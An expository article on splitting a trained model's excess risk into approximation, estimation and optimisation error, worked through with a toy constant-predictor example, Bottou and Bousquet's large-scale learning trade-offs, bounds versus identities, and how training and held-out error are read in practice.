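# Splitting a trained network's prediction error into optimisation, generalisation and approximation parts, and what the split can show

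## Risk, training error, held-out error and the predictors they are compared with

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how rules inferred from examples carry over to new cases. Its error decomposition splits a trained model's shortfall into three parts that add up to the whole. Approximation error comes from what the chosen kind of model cannot represent, estimation (or generalisation) error from learning from a limited number of examples, and optimisation error from ending training short of the best available fit. Theorists use the decomposition to prove guarantees, and engineers use it, often informally, to explain why a model failed.

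In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for machine-learning teams, Ng (2018) imagines a start-up whose neural network is not yet good enough at finding cats in photographs. The team could collect more pictures, train for longer, change the network's size or change its architecture, and it might lose months if it chooses badly. Ng holds that most problems come with clues about which remedy is worth trying. The clues teams use most often are the model's error on its training examples and its error on held-out examples. The three-part sum seems to turn these into advice: longer training for optimisation error, more data for estimation error, and another architecture for approximation error. How far a team can trust that advice depends on what the two errors measure and on the ideal predictors with which the sum compares the model.

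### Loss, risk and training error

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and outputs a guess at the outcome y. A loss function, written ℓ, measures how bad each guess is. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For predicting quantities, the common choice is squared error, (y − f(x))², which penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total. As Bach (2020) points out in *Learning theory from first principles*, the choice of loss in principle belongs to the final user, because the user will judge the model by it.

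Now suppose that pairs of inputs and outcomes come from a fixed probability distribution P, the training distribution. The population risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole of P:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

where E averages over every pair (x, y) that P can produce, weighting each by its probability. The word "risk" has nothing to do with danger here, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), whose readers care a good deal about danger, has a footnote to keep the two meanings apart. For any fixed predictor the population risk is a definite number. Outside invented examples nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows P.

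What people do have is a sample of n pairs from P. The average loss over that sample is the training error, also called the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the training examples i = 1, …, n.

The training error of a predictor chosen without looking at the sample would be an unbiased estimate of its population risk. But training fits the predictor to the sample, so its error on those examples tends to be lower than its error on new ones.

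Held-out error estimates risk better because it averages the loss over examples that also come from P but played no part in training. The estimate is rough when the held-out set is small. Ng gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.1%. A hundred held-out examples are too few to distinguish them, but Ng says ten thousand give a good chance of doing so. That is optimistic, because an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on a hundred examples and 0.3 points on ten thousand. The larger set will therefore reveal a gap of 0.1 points only if the two classifiers make nearly all the same mistakes.

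A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that tries forty variants and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error has, in a weak sense, trained on that set. For this reason Bach divides the data in three: a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the size of the network, and a test set that, strictly, one may use only once. Bach also uses "testing error" as another name for the population risk, whereas many engineers use it to mean the error measured on a test set.

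All of this assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the data the model meets in use come from the same distribution. Bach calls this assumption classical but says it is never met in practice. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case where it clearly fails. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose carefully which compounds to test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample. When the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in training, held-out error estimates the error on the training distribution rather than the error in use, however large the held-out set is.

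### Hypothesis classes and overfitting

Training searches a limited set of functions, called the hypothesis class. It contains every function that a network with a fixed architecture (its layers, their widths and the operations that connect them) can compute as its weights vary. Theorists often narrow the class by capping the size of the weights, as the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. One architecture can therefore give rise to several classes, and a statement about what "the class" can represent needs to specify which one. The class need not contain the true relation between inputs and outcomes. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) treats it as a working model that may only approximate that relation.

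A richer class can always fit the training examples at least as well as any class it contains. It can also overfit, which the textbook chapter *Generalization* defines as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. Bach shows this by fitting polynomials to 20 points from a quadratic curve with random noise added. The classes are the polynomials of degree 0 (constants), 1 (straight lines) and so on up to 15, each fitted by minimising squared error on those points.

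| Degree of polynomial | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 11.42 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 14,526.11 |

Training error never rises as the degree goes up. Test error is lowest at degree 2, the degree of the true curve, stays near that level for a while and then rises steeply, because a polynomial with almost as many coefficients as there are points can pass close to all of them and swing wildly in between. Overfitting need not be this severe, and its effect is milder in other classes of predictor. The constant in the top row underfits, so its two errors are close together and both high. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a predictor "generalises well" when its training error is close to its population risk, and they warn that such a predictor can still be bad.

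### Four predictors

Whether a test error of 0.07 is good or bad depends on how low the error could have been. To judge this, learning theory compares the trained model with three other predictors, each the best under some idealised conditions.

The Bayes predictor has the lowest population risk, called the Bayes risk, among all functions from inputs to outcomes, whether or not any network could compute them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) constructs one for predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The predictor guesses whichever sex is more common in the population at each number of rings, which is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. It is often wrong, because there are nearly as many males as females at most ring numbers, but no other rule based only on rings makes fewer mistakes.

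As in the snail example, the Bayes risk is usually above zero, and it depends on what information the predictor is given. Someone who also measured the length of the shell might do better. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf attribute the remaining error to overlap between the categories and to mistakes by the people who label the data. Both count towards the Bayes risk, so labelling mistakes raise the lowest measured error that any model can achieve, even one that is right where the labellers were wrong.

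The Bayes predictor also changes with the loss. Under squared error it is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome among all cases that share the input x. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) restates this standard fact in its primer. Under absolute error, |y − f(x)|, it is the conditional median. When two predictions for an input tie for the lowest expected loss, there can be several Bayes predictors, all with the same risk.

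The best-in-class predictor has the lowest population risk of any predictor in the hypothesis class. Training would find it with unlimited data and a flawless search. For squared error, *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) writes a predictor's risk as a noise term that no learner can reduce plus the average squared distance between the predictor and the conditional mean. The best-in-class predictor is therefore the member of the class closest to the conditional mean, as measured by squared distance averaged over P.

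The empirical risk minimiser is the member of the class with the lowest training error on the n examples, so a different sample would generally produce a different one. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* justifies using it on the grounds that population risk cannot be computed, so we minimise empirical risk instead and assume that the result has a population risk close to the lowest in the class. This assumption can fail. The degree-15 polynomial fitted to 20 examples is an empirical risk minimiser, but it is a terrible predictor. For the assumption to become true as the sample grows, Vapnik requires training error to converge to population risk uniformly over the whole class, not just for each function separately.

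The returned model is the one the training run produced. Older theory treated it as the empirical risk minimiser, but Bottou and Bousquet distinguish the two in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They suppose that the training algorithm stops at a function whose training error is within some tolerance of the lowest in the class. They argue that stopping early can be sensible because there is little point in minimising the training error to many decimal places when it only approximates the population risk. The same four predictors appear in recent work such as the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) and the review by Jiao and colleagues, who observe that analyses built around a hypothesis class still often assume exact minimisation.

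| Predictor | What it minimises | Where it comes from | What one would need to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Population risk | All functions | Knowledge of P |
| Best-in-class | Population risk | The hypothesis class | Unlimited data and a perfect search |
| Empirical risk minimiser | Training error | The hypothesis class | The actual sample and a perfect search |
| Returned model | Training error, approximately | The hypothesis class | One training run |

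Of the four predictors, only the returned model is available in practice. Researchers can compute its training error exactly and estimate its population risk from held-out examples. The Bayes and best-in-class predictors are known only by their definitions. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) states that the Bayes predictor is a theoretical reference that need not be computable or learnable.

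The empirical risk minimiser is defined on the actual sample but assumes a perfect search over the class. In simple classes it is easy to find. For example, if the class contains only constants and the loss is squared error, the minimiser is the average of the observed outcomes, as van der Laan notes. For a neural network, there is in general no practical way to check that no other weights would fit the sample better, unless the loss cannot be negative and the training error has reached zero. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that each of their reference predictors is unique, but a large network can often fit the same examples perfectly in many ways, and these solutions can differ in population risk.

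The three parts add up to the excess risk, which is the population risk of the returned model minus the Bayes risk. (van der Laan uses the same term for the distance from the best-in-class predictor, which is smaller whenever the class leaves out the Bayes predictor.) The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* states that both the risk and the excess risk are unknown in practice. Held-out data help estimate the risk but not the excess risk, because testing the returned model on more examples doesn't show how well the best possible predictor would have done on them.

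### A toy problem

In an invented problem the inventor knows P, and can work out every one of these quantities by hand. Let the input x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the outcome be

y = 0.5x + ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of x. The loss is squared error. The hypothesis class contains only constant predictions: a member of the class outputs the same number c whatever the input. One can think of it as a network stripped down to a single adjustable weight, the bias of its output unit.

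The population risk of the constant c is the average of (0.5x + ε − c)². Expanding the square gives the average of (0.5x − c)², plus the average of ε², plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean 0 and is independent of x, and the average of ε² is its variance, 1. That leaves the two equally likely inputs:

R(c) = 1 + ½(0.5 − c)² + ½(−0.5 − c)² = 1 + 0.25 + c² = 1.25 + c²

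The Bayes predictor is the conditional mean of y given x, which is 0.5x. It predicts 0.5 when x is +1 and −0.5 when x is −1. Its only error is the noise, so the Bayes risk is 1. A constant predictor gives the same output c for both inputs and has a population risk of 1.25 + c². The best constant is therefore c = 0, with a risk of 1.25.

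## The three-part decomposition and the sign of each part

In the toy problem, the Bayes risk of 1 and the best constant's risk of 1.25 depend only on P. The other two risks depend on a sample and a training run. Suppose the sample has five examples whose outcomes average 0.6. An average this far from 0 is not unusual, because the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1.25, so the average of five has a standard deviation of 0.5. The empirical risk minimiser predicts the sample mean, 0.6, for every input, and its population risk is 1.25 + 0.6² = 1.61.

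Training starts at c = 0 and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the training error. Suppose each step moves c halfway to the sample mean, and the run stops after one step, at c = 0.3. The returned model's population risk is 1.25 + 0.3² = 1.34, which is lower than the 1.61 the run would have approached had it continued.

### The identity

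To split the excess risk, subtract and add back the risk of the empirical risk minimiser (ERM), then do the same with the risk of the best-in-class predictor:

R(returned) − R(Bayes) = [R(returned) − R(ERM)] + [R(ERM) − R(best-in-class)] + [R(best-in-class) − R(Bayes)]

The brackets on the right are the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error, in that order. The two intermediate risks each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The equation holds for any data, network or training method, as long as the four risks exist and are finite. Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that it also holds for any loss, unlike the bias–variance decomposition, which many writers confuse with it.

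In the toy problem the parts come to:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 1.25 − 1 | 0.25 |
| Estimation error | 1.61 − 1.25 | 0.36 |
| Optimisation error | 1.34 − 1.61 | −0.27 |
| Excess risk | 1.34 − 1 | 0.34 |

The empirical optimisation gap, which compares training errors instead of population risks, has the opposite sign. For any constant c, the training error equals the sample mean's training error plus (c − 0.6)², so at c = 0.3 the gap is +0.09. Finishing the run would have lowered the training error but raised the population risk.

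### Why only the optimisation error can be negative

The approximation error cannot be negative, because the Bayes predictor has the lowest risk of all functions, including the best-in-class predictor. The estimation error cannot be negative either, because the best-in-class predictor has the lowest risk in the class, and the empirical risk minimiser belongs to that class. The optimisation error can be negative, because the empirical risk minimiser is the best member of the class on the training examples, and another member may well have lower risk on the whole population. Rosenberg (2018) notes in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, a set of lecture slides, that the optimisation error can be negative but the corresponding difference in training error cannot.

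The optimisation error has a lower bound. The returned model belongs to the class, so its risk is at least that of the best-in-class predictor, and a negative optimisation error can at most cancel the estimation error. Had the toy run stayed at c = 0, the optimisation error would have been −0.36 and the excess risk 0.25. All of that excess risk would have been approximation error, so no stopping rule could have lowered it.

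Stopping early helped because of where the run began. The sample mean happened to be 0.6 above the best constant, 0, and training was moving from 0 towards 0.6, so every earlier point on the path had a lower population risk than the end. If the run begins at c = 1.2 instead, one step halfway to the sample mean gives c = 0.9. The empirical optimisation gap is again 0.3² = 0.09, but the population risk is now 1.25 + 0.81 = 2.06 and the optimisation error is +0.45. The same empirical optimisation gap can therefore occur with an optimisation error of either sign.

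How often early stopping helps also depends on sample size, and a stopping rule that helps on a small sample can hurt on a large one. Suppose we add a fixed number m to every outcome, so that the best constant is m, and training starts at 0 and stops halfway to the sample mean. Averaged over samples of n examples, the full minimiser's risk exceeds that of the best constant by 1.25/n. The halfway model's risk exceeds it by m²/4 + 1.25/(4n), where the first term comes from stopping short of m and the second from the remaining sampling noise. Stopping halfway therefore gives a lower average risk only if m² is below 3.75/n, which means m must be within about 0.87 of the starting point with five examples and within about 0.087 with five hundred.

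These averages differ from the figures for a single sample, though the conclusions about signs hold for both. Bottou and Bousquet average each part over random draws of the training set, whereas Brown and Ali write the identity for a single training set, which makes the estimation error random while the approximation error stays fixed. In the toy problem, the estimation error is 0.36 for the sample at hand and 0.25 on average over samples of five.

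If several predictors tie for the lowest training error, the split between estimation error and optimisation error can depend on which predictor the analyst uses as the reference, but the sum of the two errors stays the same.

### Where the third term came from

Brown and Ali credit the two-part version, approximation plus estimation, to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, the founders of statistical learning theory, and the optimisation term to Bottou and Bousquet's 2007 paper. According to Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, the founders' later works had already divided arguments about learning into three before 2007: what the model can approximate, how well the induction principle estimates, and what the learning algorithm computes. Bottou and Bousquet measured the effect of computation as an amount of population risk, in the same units as the other two parts, so that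 one could trade the three against each other.

Their reason was practical. Bottou recalled that the volume of available data had been growing much faster than computing power, in an interview Facebook (2018) published when the paper won a prize for lasting influence at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A team with more data than it can process has to decide how to spend its computing time. Bottou and Bousquet framed this decision as an optimisation problem, in which the team chooses the class of functions, the number of examples n and the tolerance ρ (how far above the lowest training error the run may stop) to minimise the sum of the three parts. The team is limited by the number of examples available and its computing-time budget.

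A problem is called small-scale when the number of examples is the binding limit. The team can then use every example, make ρ as small as it likes, and weigh only approximation error against estimation error. A problem is large-scale when computing time is the binding limit, and the choices of class, number of examples and ρ then affect one another. Bottou's slides give the example of a small ρ, which reduces the optimisation error. Reaching it in the available time requires a smaller class, which raises approximation error, or fewer examples, which raises estimation error. The names have little to do with absolute size, so a problem with a million examples is small-scale if the team has time to train on all of them to the end.

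Bottou and Bousquet summarise how the parts typically move when one choice increases and the others stay put:

| | Larger class | More examples | Looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | – | – |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | – |
| Optimisation error | no simple rule | no simple rule | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

Rosenberg quantifies some of these movements in an example with an invented distribution. Points are spread evenly over a square, and each is orange or blue. The probability of orange is 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the Bayes risk is 0.1. The classes are decision trees, which classify a point by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one coordinate. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests it may apply to a point. Such a tree can only approximate the diagonal by a staircase, and deeper trees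 can have finer steps.

| Depth | Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimisation error | Risk of the fitted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.121 |

(Because of rounding, some totals differ by 0.001 from the sum of their parts.) With 1,024 examples, depth 4 is the best compromise. With eight times as many, the depth-8 tree beats it, because the extra data have removed most of its estimation error. The step from depth 3 to depth 4 seems to break the rule that a larger class has a larger estimation error, but Rosenberg's margins of about 0.005 are too wide to tell. Even in this invented example, the table gives only the sum of estimation and optimisation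 error. Separating them would require the tree with the lowest training error at each depth.

### Poor optimisers that learn well

The large-scale regime led Bottou and Bousquet to their best-known result. Ordinary gradient descent looks at all n examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) looks at one example, picked at random, and takes a step on that evidence alone. Its steps are cheap and noisy. Up to constant factors, the paper's bounds on the two methods are these:

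| | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one step | nd | d |
| Steps to reach tolerance ρ | κ log(1/ρ) | νκ²/ρ |
| Time to reach tolerance ρ | ndκ log(1/ρ) | dνκ²/ρ |
| Time to bring the learning error down to ε | d²κ ε^(−1/α) log²(1/ε) | dνκ²/ε |

Here d is the number of weights, κ measures how unevenly the training error curves in different directions, and ν reflects how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. The exponent α, between ½ and 1, determines how quickly the estimation error shrinks with more data. The learning error ε is what remains of the bound on excess risk after subtracting a multiple of the approximation error.

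SGD is slow at minimising training error. To reduce ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001, gradient descent needs about twice as many steps and SGD a hundred times as many. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet call SGD "a mediocre optimization algorithm". But the time SGD needs does not depend on the number of examples, and learning does not require a very small ρ. The last row of the table therefore sets ρ to about the size of the statistical error. If α is ½, reducing ε tenfold multiplies the computing time by more than a hundred for gradient descent and by ten for SGD. Methods that also use the curvature of the training error improve the constants and some logarithms, but leave this comparison largely unchanged.

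The review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes the same case by comparing algorithms under a fixed time budget, and warns against the more tempting comparison on a fixed training set. *Starting Small* (2016) concludes that it may be better to train thoroughly on part of the data than less thoroughly on all of it, because with a fixed amount of computation the optimisation error typically grows with the number of examples while the estimation error shrinks.

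It is less clear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Bottou and Bousquet proved their rates for predictors that depend linearly on their weights, with a convex training error (which has no local minima above the global minimum). They also held the class fixed, so approximation error played no role in the comparison. Deep networks meet neither of the first two conditions. Bottou told Facebook that SGD worked even better than the framework had predicted, because of helpful effects the analysis left out, and that the optimisation of deep networks was still poorly understood. The framework explains why leaving optimisation unfinished can be worthwhile, but it is a weak guide to how much it helps.

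The table of typical movements lists tendencies, which can fail. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some architectures in practical use have so many parameters that the classical trade-off between approximation and complexity would imply that learning is impossible. These architectures learn anyway, so a larger class does not always have a larger estimation error. A looser tolerance does not always increase the optimisation error either. In the toy problem, loosening the tolerance from 0 to 0.09 allowed the optimisation error to fall from 0 to −0.27. The identity holds in all such cases because it does not depend on how the individual parts move.

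### Identities and upper bounds

Most theoretical papers that speak of a three-part error decomposition prove something else, an inequality. Their aim is a guarantee: with this network, this much data and this training method, the excess risk will not exceed a certain amount. The review by Jiao and colleagues shows how such a guarantee arises. Take any fixed member g of the class. The returned model's risk exceeds the risk of g by exactly

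[R(returned) − R̂(returned)] + [R̂(returned) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)]

where R̂ is the training error. The middle bracket is at most the empirical optimisation gap. Each outer bracket is the difference between population risk and training error for one predictor. Nobody knows these differences, so the proof replaces each by the uniform deviation, which is the largest such difference, in absolute value, for any predictor in the class. Choosing g to be the best-in-class predictor then gives

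excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × uniform deviation + empirical optimisation gap

The review averages both sides over training samples and calls the result the symmetric decomposition. The deviation counts twice because the proof uses it for two predictors, the returned model and g.

In the toy problem, the bound is much larger than the actual excess risk. Suppose the constants range from −1 to 1 and the squares of the five outcomes average 1.25, as they do in the population. The training error of c is then 1.25 − 1.2c + c² and the population risk is 1.25 + c². These differ by 1.2c, so the uniform deviation is 1.2, attained at c = −1 and c = 1. The bound is 0.25 + 2.4 + 0.09 = 2.74, about eight times the actual excess risk of 0.34.

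Approximation error accounts for 0.25 of the 0.34, and the other two parts nearly cancel. Reading the terms of this bound as shares of the error would instead attribute 88% of it to the limited sample. Widening the range of the constants to run from −2 to 2 raises the bound to 5.14, although the four predictors and their risks don't change. With no limit on the constants, the bound is infinite. It holds in every case because it is only an upper limit.

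The weights in a bound also depend on the proof. Jiao and colleagues also give an asymmetric version, in which the approximation error and the empirical optimisation gap each have a coefficient of 2 instead of 1, and a different statistical term replaces the uniform deviation. Under suitable conditions, that term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the bound is better for large samples. The approximation error of a given network class is the same in both versions, so its coefficient is not evidence about why a particular model failed.

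Guarantees of this kind are as old as the theory. In the paper on risk minimisation, Vapnik bounds a classifier's population risk by its training error plus a margin:

√[ (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n ]

Here η is the probability that the guarantee fails, and h is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With h = 10, a thousand examples and η = 0.05, the margin is about 0.26. Raising h to 1,000 makes the margin 1.3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Vapnik proposed choosing the class with the lowest sum of training error and margin. This is a sensible way to pick a class, and it doesn't require estimating how much of the error came from each source.

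For deep networks the guarantees can be looser still. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2020) bounds all three sources of error together, which few had done. Its training method draws many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest training error, without any gradient steps. The theorem controls approximation error through a condition on the size of the network, optimisation error through a term that falls with the number of random draws, and generalisation error through a term that falls with the number of examples. For a function of ten inputs whose slope never exceeds 1, and a target error of 0.1, the size condition requires more than 10²⁴ layers. Beck and colleagues say that their rates are far from optimal, and that they wanted a complete proof. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023), by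 Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger, builds an overall estimate in the same way.

Bounds and identities are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms for both. *Starting Small* calls its upper bound an "additive decomposition", and Jiao and colleagues use "decomposition" for both of their inequalities. The term "optimisation error" is more confusing because its definition varies. Bottou and Bousquet, Rosenberg, and Brown and Ali define it on the population, as the identity requires. *Starting Small* and Jiao and colleagues define it on the training data, where it can never be negative and where one can study it directly by analysing the training algorithm.

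Bottou and Bousquet distinguish the optimisation error from the training-data tolerance, which they call ρ, but they add that the optimisation error is comparable to ρ in magnitude. Their derivation supports only a weaker claim, an upper limit on the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. In the toy problem, the gap on the training data is 0.09, while the optimisation error is three times as large and has the opposite sign. A reader who takes the approximation and estimation errors from one paper and the optimisation error from another may add 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09 to get 0.70, about twice the excess risk that the parts should add up to.

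## Reading the parts from training error and held-out error

Written out as an argument, the usual inference from training error and held-out error to the parts of the decomposition has five steps:

1. The hypothesis class can represent the answer, so the approximation error is close to zero.
2. The labels are almost free of noise, so the Bayes risk is close to zero.
3. Any training error must therefore come from failed optimisation.
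4. The generalisation gap, which is the held-out error minus the training error, measures failed generalisation.
5. Each failure has its own remedy: longer or better training for optimisation, and more data for generalisation.

If both premises hold exactly, some member of the class makes no mistakes on P and therefore none on the sample, so the lowest training error in the class is zero. The returned model's training error then equals its empirical optimisation gap, and step 3 follows. Without the premises, step 3 fails. For example, if the best fit in the class gets 1.5% of the training examples wrong, a run that ends at 2% training error has a gap of only 0.5 percentage points. Waiting for training to settle does not reveal that gap. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that a neural network can come to rest at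 a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, without being near the global minimum.

Step 4 needs more than the two premises. With no Bayes risk and no approximation error, the held-out error estimates the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. Subtracting the training error gives

generalisation gap = estimation error + (optimisation error − empirical optimisation gap)

The generalisation gap therefore equals the estimation error only if unfinished training raises the error on the population by as much as it raises the error on the sample. In the toy problem, it raised the error on the sample but lowered it on the population.

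Step 5 assumes that a remedy for one part doesn't change the others. Ng lists early stopping as a way to shrink the generalisation gap that also raises training error. By the usual argument, a team that stops early for this reason should attribute the resulting training error to failed optimisation and train longer, which would undo the remedy. For a high training error, Ng first suggests a larger network, then better input features, weaker regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage complicated fits) or a different architecture.

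### Two measurements and four unknowns

Without the premises, a team has four unknowns: the Bayes risk and the three errors. The held-out error estimates their sum. One might hope for a second equation from the training error, but the four unknowns are all population risks or differences between them, and the training error is not a sum of any of them. It provides only an inequality. The best-in-class predictor does not depend on the sample, so its training error is on average equal to its population risk, which is the Bayes risk plus the approximation error. The empirical risk minimiser fits the sample at least as well. On average over samples, therefore,

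training error − empirical optimisation gap ≤ Bayes risk + approximation error

and this brings in a fifth unknown, the gap on the left.

The toy problem shows how wrong the usual reading can be. The returned model, c = 0.3, has a training error of 0.98 and a population risk of 1.34. On the usual reading, 0.98 would be due to optimisation and 0.36 to generalisation. The optimisation error is actually −0.27, and the 0.36 matches the estimation error only because of where the run stopped. At the end of the run, the model would be the sample mean, with a training error of 0.89 and a population risk of 1.61. The gap would then be 0.72, twice the estimation error, because the sample mean's training error is 0.36 below the best constant's risk of 1.25 and its population risk is 0.36 above it.

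### One pair of errors, three causes

Suppose a network for recognising cats has a training error of 2% and a held-out error of 7%. At least three situations could produce these numbers. The table gives the parts of the error in percentage points.

| Source of the 2% | Bayes risk | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimisation error | Remedy for the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0 | 0 | 7 | Finish the run |
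| Wrong labels | 2 | 0 | 5 | Correct the labels |
| Inadequate architecture | 0 | at least 2 | at most 5 | Change the architecture |

In the first situation, the labels are correct, the class contains a perfect classifier, and the team stopped the run while the training error was still falling. Finishing the run would remove the 2% training error, but it could lower or raise the 7% held-out error. If the held-out error ends at 5%, the estimation error is 5 points and the optimisation error is 2, which matches the usual argument. If it ends at 8%, the estimation error is 8 points and the optimisation error is −1, so the team was right to stop.

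In the second case, labellers flipped 2% of the labels at random in both sets, and the network gives the true answer for every training photograph, so its training errors are all labelling mistakes. Longer training might remove them, because a flexible network can memorise wrong labels, but this would not make it better at recognising cats and could make it worse. Correcting the held-out labels would lower the measured held-out error from 7% to about 5.2% without changing the network, because a true error rate of e gives a measured error of 0.98e + 0.02(1 − e).

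In the third case, the first layer shrinks every photograph so much that distant cats vanish, and 2% of the training photographs show such a cat. More training won't help, because the run has already found the best fit in the class. Checking the labels won't help either. More photographs may narrow the gap between training and held-out error but cannot remove the 2%. The team needs a first layer that keeps more detail. If the team had shrunk the photographs before storing them, no network could recover the distant cats. The same 2% would then be Bayes risk, and the team would need to collect larger images.

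### Training error as a measure of approximation error

The usual argument assumes that the approximation error is zero and attributes the training error to optimisation. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, instead use the training error to estimate the approximation error, and the generalisation gap to estimate the estimation error. Their estimate of the approximation error is the lowest training error in the model class, so using a real run's training error assumes that the run reached that minimum. On their reading, the cat network's 2% training error suggests a limitation of the architecture.

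In the main text of their paper, they also set the Bayes risk to zero. They explain in an appendix that it is hard to estimate but unnecessary for comparing models, since it depends only on the task. That is a good reason when ranking models on one task, but not when estimating how much of one model's error a team could remove. They add that training error underestimates the best-in-class risk, and that one could extend the decomposition with a separate optimisation error.

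Dubois and colleagues mainly study self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation. A probe, usually a simple linear classifier, then learns from labelled images to predict each image's label from its representation. Dubois and colleagues compare the risk in four settings, each more restricted than the one before, and estimate each risk without pretraining another encoder.

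| Setting | Estimate of its risk | Part added by this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder and probe that the architectures allow | Training error of an ordinary supervised network with the same architecture | Approximation |
| Self-supervised encoder, with unlimited data for encoder and probe | Probe's error on images that both have trained on | Representation usability |
| The same, with limited data for the probe | Probe's error on images that only the encoder has trained on | Probe generalisation |
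| Limited data for both | Error on test images that neither has trained on | Encoder generalisation |

They applied these estimators to 169 vision models from seven years of research, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Poor representation usability was once the largest source of error, but usability improved steadily between 2016 and 2019, and by 2023 probe generalisation was the largest source. Encoder generalisation error was small throughout. They judged the approximation error negligible, but they estimated it from the training error of supervised networks, which they say gives too low a figure.

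The split helped to predict which models would do well with few labels. SwAV with a wide convolutional network had more usable representations than MSN with a large vision transformer, but a higher probe generalisation error. SwAV was slightly more accurate with all the ImageNet labels (76% against 74%) but far less accurate with three labelled images per class (37% against 63%). Dubois and colleagues caution that their analyses of design choices do not establish causes, and that their selection of models may be biased because they pretrained only 14 of the encoders themselves.

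They also note that a different path through the same quantities gives a different decomposition. For instance, one could limit the encoder's data before the probe's. The total would stay the same, but the two generalisation errors could change. Their findings barely changed when they tried this, but the order could still matter in other cases.

The ordinary supervised decomposition can also be split in more than one way. Dubois and colleagues describe a version that introduces the training algorithm before the finite sample. Its algorithmic error is how far the algorithm would fall short of the best-in-class predictor with unlimited data, and its generalisation error is the further error from using a finite sample. In the toy problem, the sample mean would be 0 with unlimited data, and a run that starts at 0 would stay there. The algorithmic error is therefore 0 and the generalisation error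 is 1.34 − 1.25 = 0.09. For the same model, the three-part identity gives an estimation error of 0.36 and an optimisation error of −0.27. Both pairs add up to 0.09, but unfinished training appears to have an effect only in the three-part identity.

### Human error as a stand-in for Bayes risk

An estimate of the Bayes risk would remove one of the four unknowns. Ng estimates it by asking people to do the task and using their error rate. In one of his examples, a speech recogniser has a training error of 15% and a development error (his term for held-out error) of 30%. If the best possible system would make almost no mistakes, both the training error and the 15-point gap between them need work. But if 14% of the clips are so noisy that people can't make out the words, only one point of the training error is avoidable, and almost all the room for improvement is in the gap.

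The right group of people to measure depends on the purpose. For a medical imaging task, Ng imagines error rates of 15% for an untrained person, 10% for a junior doctor, 5% for an experienced doctor and 2% for a team of doctors who discuss each image. He uses 2% as the estimate of the optimal error, or Bayes risk, because it cannot be higher than an error rate that somebody achieves. The Bayes risk may be lower than 2%, so the avoidable error may be larger than the comparison suggests. Even a perfect estimate of the Bayes risk would not show how much of the avoidable training error comes from the architecture and how much from optimisation.

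The method works worst near human-level performance, where a team most needs precision. Ng's lecture *Understanding human level performance* explains that when a model is far from human level, it is clear whether to work on the training error or on the gap between training and held-out error, but near human level the two are hard to tell apart. Once a system has an error rate of 8% on a task where people have 10%, human error no longer shows how much further the system could improve. Human error is also a poor reference for tasks such as recommending books, where people are poor judges.

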